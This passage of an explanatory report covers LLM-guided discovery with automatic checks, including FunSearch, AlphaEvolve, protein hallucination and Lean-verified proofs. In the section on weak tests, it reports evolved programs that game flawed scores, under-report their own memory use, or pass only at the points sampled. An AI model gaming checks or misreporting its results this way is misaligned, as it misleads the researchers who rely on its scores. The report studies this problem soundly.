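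Judges can also reject ideas for being too original. In HIC-Bench, judges must flag any answer that contradicts established scientific principles. This rule would usually catch nonsense, but it would also catch a correct theory that overturned one of those principles.

Writing stories is a poor substitute for forming theories, because a writer can change the facts to suit the plot while a theory has to fit existing evidence. Solving programming puzzles is closer, since a solution must obey fixed rules and pass tests. But contest problems have known solutions, whereas a scientist may be looking for an explanation nobody has found. Banerjee and colleagues accept that both tasks are only proxies for forming hypotheses. NeoCoder could come closer to measuring discovery by counting new techniques only in programs that work.

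In these experiments, DoLa, a lower temperature and steering towards accuracy all tended to make the output less varied or less original by the measures used. All three methods change the probabilities of words in whatever the model is writing, including stories and suggestions. Chain-of-verification, which adds a check after the first draft, did not have this effect in most models. The experiments do not establish a general trade-off between avoiding hallucination and having new ideas.

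Training a model to abstain might make it less likely to offer an unsupported idea as a guess. None of these experiments compared a model before and after such training, but a researcher could do so by asking it for hypotheses both times and then testing them.

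## Discovery when every guess is checked

Most of the creativity experiments rated ideas by how original they looked, without checking whether they were right. In some fields a program can test an idea within seconds, so researchers can let a language model guess freely and keep only the guesses that pass.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a system of this kind, FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). They describe the language model as the source of ideas and the program that scores them as a guard against "confabulations". FunSearch works in a loop:

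1. A person writes a scoring program and a simple starting program.
2. FunSearch picks two programs from its database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt.
3. The language model writes a new program meant to improve on them.
4. The scoring program runs it. If it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise it goes into the database with its score.
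5. The loop returns to step 2.

FunSearch evolves several separate groups of programs in parallel so that the search doesn't get stuck on one approach. Every four hours, it clears the worse half of the groups and restarts each of them from the best program of a surviving group.

The best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and three points count as being on a line if their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of three. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would put three points on a line, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

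In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512. Such a set is hard to find but easy to check, because any two points determine the one point that would complete a line. A program can verify the result by confirming that, for each of the 130,816 pairs, this third point is not in the set.

The model wrote only the code that ranked the points. Code written by people then added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line, so the result was always a valid cap set and a bad ranking only made it smaller. Only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points.

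The guesses still had to be plausible. On a related problem, FunSearch found a complete solution in two of five runs. When random edits to the code replaced the language model, no run came close to one, even after more than 50 million programs. Generating two million programs with an open model would cost an estimated $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent each.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, edits whole files of code instead of one short function, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, from a method published in 1969, was 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

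AlphaEvolve can save computation by testing programs on easy cases first and dropping those that fail. It works only on tasks that a machine can grade, which excludes anything that needs manual experiments.

### How many guesses fail

Three papers on similar searches report the number of failures. *MadEvolve* (2026) had models rewrite programs that cosmologists use to study the distribution of matter in the universe. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) used problems from programming contests. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026) had a model design image-recognition networks.

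| Search | Proposals | How many passed |
|---|---|---|
| *MadEvolve*, four runs | 2,126 programs | 54.5–85.7% ran without errors, and 13.4–30.4% beat the program they came from |
| *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, one problem | 3,779 programs | 14.9% passed every public test |
| *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery* | 220 network designs | 9% passed the structural checks |

A search can also stall if the score doesn't distinguish between failures. In nine runs on the contest problem, one method never found a working program, because it kept building on an early attempt that passed no tests. Every other failure also scored zero, so nothing replaced it.

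Even a successful search wastes most of its effort. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each. Typically, only four to six successive edits led from the starting program to the best one. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, so part of what looks like invention is tuning. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

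### What a weak test lets through

A search that tries thousands of programs may exploit a flaw in the test instead of solving the problem. One task in *MadEvolve* was to reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe. The score averaged accuracy equally over small and large scales, and the search found programs that gained a little at small scales by doing much worse at large ones. These programs scored well but were useless to cosmologists, who mainly needed the large scales. A penalty for poor large-scale accuracy fixed the flaw.

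*Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for programs that decide what a computer should keep in its cache, a small, fast memory. All fifty programs under-reported how much extra memory they used, which accounted for part of their apparent improvement of 3% to 5.1%. This under-reporting resembles a confident fabrication, since the test relied on a false figure from the model's own code.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, saw a similar "cheating phenomenon" when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. If a function must never be negative and the test checks it at 1,000 points, the search may produce a function that dips below zero between them.

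Good tests can take a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Protein "hallucination"

Researchers who design proteins use "hallucination" for a deliberate method, much as image researchers once spoke of "face hallucination". They start with a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, and search for a sequence that gets the prediction they want. *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, a review, outlines the original version, introduced in 2020:

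1. Start with a random sequence. The network's map of how parts of the chain fit together is blurred, because it predicts no definite shape.
2. Change the sequence slightly and run the network again.
3. Favour changes that make the map sharper, which means the network predicts a more definite shape.
4. Repeat many times.

The name comes from DeepDream, a Google program that altered pictures to strengthen an image-recognition network's response to them.

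A sequence found this way is a proposal for a molecule that someone could make, so it does not misdescribe any existing protein. The prediction that comes with it can still be wrong. *De novo design of high-affinity binders of bioactive helical peptides* warns that the search can produce "adversarial" sequences, which score well by exploiting the network's weaknesses. The network's confidence can't reveal this error, because the search has selected for high confidence.

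Researchers therefore make the proteins and measure them. In the test the review describes, 62 of 129 designs were soluble and had the predicted kind of structure. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, determined the crystal structures of seven designs. These structures typically differed from the predictions by 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, and all were considerably different from known protein structures.

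Laboratory tests are slow, so researchers usually run a faster computational check first. In *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, about 74% of roughly 28,000 designs passed computational tests of whether they would fold, compared with 0.39% for an earlier method on a simpler design problem. These results are predictions that only laboratory tests can confirm.

### Proofs that a machine checks

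A program can check a cap set by going through its points, but a theorem about infinitely many cases needs a proof. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic from the axioms and results already proved, so it rejects even a convincing argument if there is a gap in it.

Georgiev and colleagues combined a search with this kind of check. AlphaEvolve proposed a way to build certain sets of points in a finite grid, and another Google system, Deep Think, derived a formula for their size and a proof. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes in several cases, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated one proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

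Ten months later, AI found a far more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model, and that the check in Lean gave other mathematicians confidence in the result.

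*Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that the agents searched for 88 hours and that formal verification took another 17. If all 10,000 ran throughout, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for a single agent. Mathematicians don't need to know how many false starts this included, because formal verification checks whether the finished proof is valid.

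Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the problem people meant to state. Suppose someone formalised the Navier–Stokes problem but forgot to require that the fluid's energy be finite. Easy examples, such as flows whose speed grows without limit with distance from the centre, would then count as breakdowns. Lean would accept a correct proof about them, even though the proof would not solve the real problem. People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

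Lean also doesn't check the ordinary-language explanation that accompanies a proof. OpenAI published both a write-up and a Lean version, and someone who reads only the write-up has to trust that it matches the Lean version.

### Research without a cheap test

Many research questions have no checker like Lean. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) used a system like AlphaEvolve to look for new interpretations of mathematical quantities. A program could check whether a proposal gave the right numbers, but not whether the interpretation was interesting. Language models gave inconsistent scores when asked to judge this, so the researchers suggest using them only to filter out programs that cheat.

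Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on AI research, which can also be hard to score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had the papers' own authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and the graders may have preferred their own approach.

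*ResearchGym* (2026), another test of research agents, lists overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the agents' recurring failures. But in one run an agent beat the solution in a paper chosen as a highlight of a major conference. Agents can succeed at such work, but someone still has to check which runs succeeded.

### Do the wrong guesses help?

These searches support the view that discovery needs unsupported ideas. Only about 3% of the runs on the cap set problem found a cap set of size 512. A model that proposed a program only when it was 75% confident of breaking the record would probably have proposed nothing. But the failed programs misled nobody, because the system discarded them or recorded their low scores.

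There is less evidence that being wrong is useful in itself. Georgiev and colleagues found that occasionally adding cheaper models sometimes worked better than using only their best ones. They suggest that the weaker models contributed different approaches, even though their ideas were generally worse. But on a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

The results for the seven models in *MadEvolve* also show no sign that more failures lead to more progress. Gemini 3 Flash had the fewest programs that failed to run (10.5%) and the highest share that improved on their predecessors (32.9%). Gemini 2.5 Flash failed most often (37.4%), and 25.7% of its programs were improvements. The comparison is rough, because not every model worked on every task. Asking for radical new approaches helped more than just telling the models to improve the program.

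The number of wrong guesses a project can tolerate depends on how they are tested. At FunSearch's prices, a million programs would cost at most about $700. The scientists who graded the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues could not have read a million of them. When people have to read the results, a model must first discard most of its bad ideas, and it can do that only as well as it can judge them.
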